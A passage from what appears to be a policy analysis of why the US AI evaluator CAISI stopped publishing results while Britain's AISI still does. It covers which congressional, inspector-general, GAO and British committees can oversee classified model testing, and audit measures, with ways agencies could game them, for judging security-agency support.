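The only reason reported for the halt is that officials were still implementing the June order. They finished the order's voluntary testing framework by the beginning of August, so this reason is weaker now, though other parts of the order may have taken longer. The administration could argue more convincingly that public scores might reveal the NSA's threshold or help attackers choose a model, and that two government bodies could confuse companies by publishing different verdicts on the same model. These are reasons to delay or edit some reports, but not to stop all of them.

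*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit over the secrecy of the testing framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government in September, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information). In October, two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

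Critics fear that officials could soften CAISI's findings, and outsiders can't tell whether this has happened if CAISI publishes nothing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that decisions of such consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). But a developer can want a capable government tester without wanting it to publish, because the developer can get the technical findings privately and a public report helps the developer mainly when the results are good.

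### Why AISI still publishes

AISI still publishes cyber results for named American models, including some from companies it depends on for early access. AISI also works closely with GCHQ's cyber centre, so help from security agencies can't by itself explain CAISI's silence. Legal status can't explain it either, since neither body has a basis in statute.

CAISI's smaller budget explains part of the gap between its output and AISI's, but it doesn't explain an instruction to stop. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, even after adding half of a $10 million federal technology loan to CAISI's budget this year.

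The most likely explanation is political. The companies AISI tests are mostly American, so a bad result seldom forces British ministers to decide whether to restrict a major British company. A CAISI report on an Anthropic model, however, could become evidence in the White House's dispute with Anthropic. According to the Just Security article, AISI's publications covered only American systems until this year, while CAISI's recent ones mostly cover Chinese models. Each government seems to find it easier to publish results about another country's companies. If Britain had a developer as important as OpenAI, AISI might come under similar pressure.

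AISI is also selective about what it publishes, and releases much less about chemistry and biology than about cyber. CAISI could do the same without giving up its classified work.

### Who can check secret work

| Overseer | Reaches the civilian evaluator? | Reaches the security agencies? |
|---|---|---|
| House Science and Senate Commerce committees | Yes, CAISI through NIST | Only in part, for example the Energy Department's research |
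| Congress's intelligence and armed services committees | Not directly | Yes, including the NSA |
| Inspectors general | Yes, through Commerce's | Yes, each within its own department or agency |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Yes | Mostly, with limits on intelligence |
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | No | Yes, GCHQ, MI5 and SIS |
| House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Yes | No |
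| Britain's National Audit Office | Yes | Yes, on spending |

The House Science Committee has watched CAISI from the start. Its leaders from both parties questioned NIST about the new institute in December 2023 (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). But Commerce can ignore the minority party. The department hadn't formally replied to any oversight request from Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, in nearly two years, according to *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). She gave it until 6 November to answer. In a letter about another programme, the committee's Democrats admitted that as the minority they couldn't compel testimony (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026).

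That will change in January 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A new chair could demand CAISI's unpublished reports and the June instruction itself. Classified results would remain harder to get, because congressional staff need clearances, though members don't, and agencies normally share intelligence only with the intelligence committees. A joint committee on AI could look at both CAISI and the NSA. However, Senate Democrats have just re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who supported such a committee, and Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

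Inspectors general investigate their own departments and usually have staff who can read the relevant secrets. The Commerce Department's inspector general could find out who stopped CAISI's reports and whether anyone changed a finding, but has no authority to audit the NSA's benchmark. That audit would fall to the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department. They could conduct a joint review, although the Defense Secretary can block some audits on national-security grounds and must then tell Congress why. Inspectors general also have less job security than they once seemed to have, since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

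GAO is probably the best American body to audit the whole arrangement, because it can trace a request from CAISI to the agency that refused it. It has cleared staff, and it accepts requests from the senior minority member of a committee as well as from the chair. Intelligence agencies are supposed to cooperate, but they can restrict GAO's access to information such as sources and methods, and GAO can't easily sue them for it.

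In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee could ask GCHQ what help it gives AISI, but AISI itself is outside the committee's remit. The committee has complained for years that intelligence-related work has moved to departments it doesn't oversee. The committee and the prime minister could bring AISI within that remit without a new law, by amending the memorandum that sets it out. The prime minister can still keep sensitive material out of the committee's published reports. For now, the Commons committee can question AISI's leaders in public, but it has no routine access to the classified evidence behind their answers.

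### Five measures and how to fake them

An auditor could judge the agencies' support with five measures. An agency could do well on any of them without giving real help, so the auditor would need to ask a further question about each.

| Measure | How to meet it on paper | What else to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a request to a cleared specialist at work | Count only the requests that succeeded | How many requests are still open, and what did the specialist change? |
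| Share of tests an agency has reviewed | Approve each test after a quick look | How many mistakes did the reviewers find? |
| Share of findings that reach the developer before release | Send a vague note on the last day | How many days were left, and did anyone test the repair? |
| Agreement between proxy and classified results | Compare only very weak and very strong models | How many dangerous models did the proxy pass? |
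| Share of findings published in some form | Publish only that a test took place | Could a reader tell whether there was a problem? |

An average wait time can be very misleading if it leaves out unfilled requests. Suppose CAISI asks for ten specialists. Four arrive after 60 days each, and the other six requests are still open after 300 days. The agencies could truthfully report an average wait of 60 days for the specialists they supplied, but the median wait across all ten requests is more than 300 days.

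CAISI could check the quality of reviews by planting mistakes. If it put ten wrong answers in a marking key and the reviewer found two, the reviewer's signature would be weak evidence that a key is correct. The agency should know that CAISI does this from time to time, but not when.

Overall agreement between tests can also be misleading. Suppose 20 models have taken both a proxy test and a classified one, and two exceeded the danger threshold on the classified test. A proxy that passed every model would agree with the classified test 90% of the time and miss both dangerous models. Even a proxy that caught both might have been lucky, since one that misses half of all dangerous models would still catch both a quarter of the time. The auditor should therefore report the number of dangerous models as well as the percentage agreement, and keep adding new models to the comparison.

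An auditor should measure the share of all completed evaluations that were published, not just of those that officials considered suitable for a report. The auditor should calculate this share separately for American and foreign models, since the body could otherwise raise its score by publishing only about foreign ones.

### How CAISI and AISI do on these measures

| Measure | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
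| Wait for a cleared specialist | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tests reviewed by an agency | Share unknown. TRAINS members regularly give feedback | Share unknown. The NCSC helped review at least one cyber range |
| Findings reaching developers before release | Share unknown. It has tested unreleased models | Share unknown, but developers have credited it with several findings |
| Agreement between proxy and classified results | Unknown | Unknown |
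| Findings published | Probably a small share, with no public report on an American model since the June halt | Share unknown, but it regularly publishes cyber results for named models |

The developers' credits are the most concrete evidence of a difference between AISI and CAISI. Transformer found that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have privately reported problems that the companies left out of the cards. The credits also don't show whether a security agency helped AISI find anything.

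CAISI's publication rate is hard to calculate because one report can cover several evaluations. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations and published only a handful of reports. It published the GLM-5.2 report 31 days after that model's release and the Kimi K3 report seven days after, so slow testing doesn't explain why later reports haven't appeared.

Both bodies could publish much of the table without revealing secrets, including the number of specialists they requested and received, the median wait (including requests still open), and the share of tests an agency reviewed. The comparison of proxy and classified scores may have to stay classified. In the United States, GAO could check it and publish only whether the proxy had missed any dangerous models.
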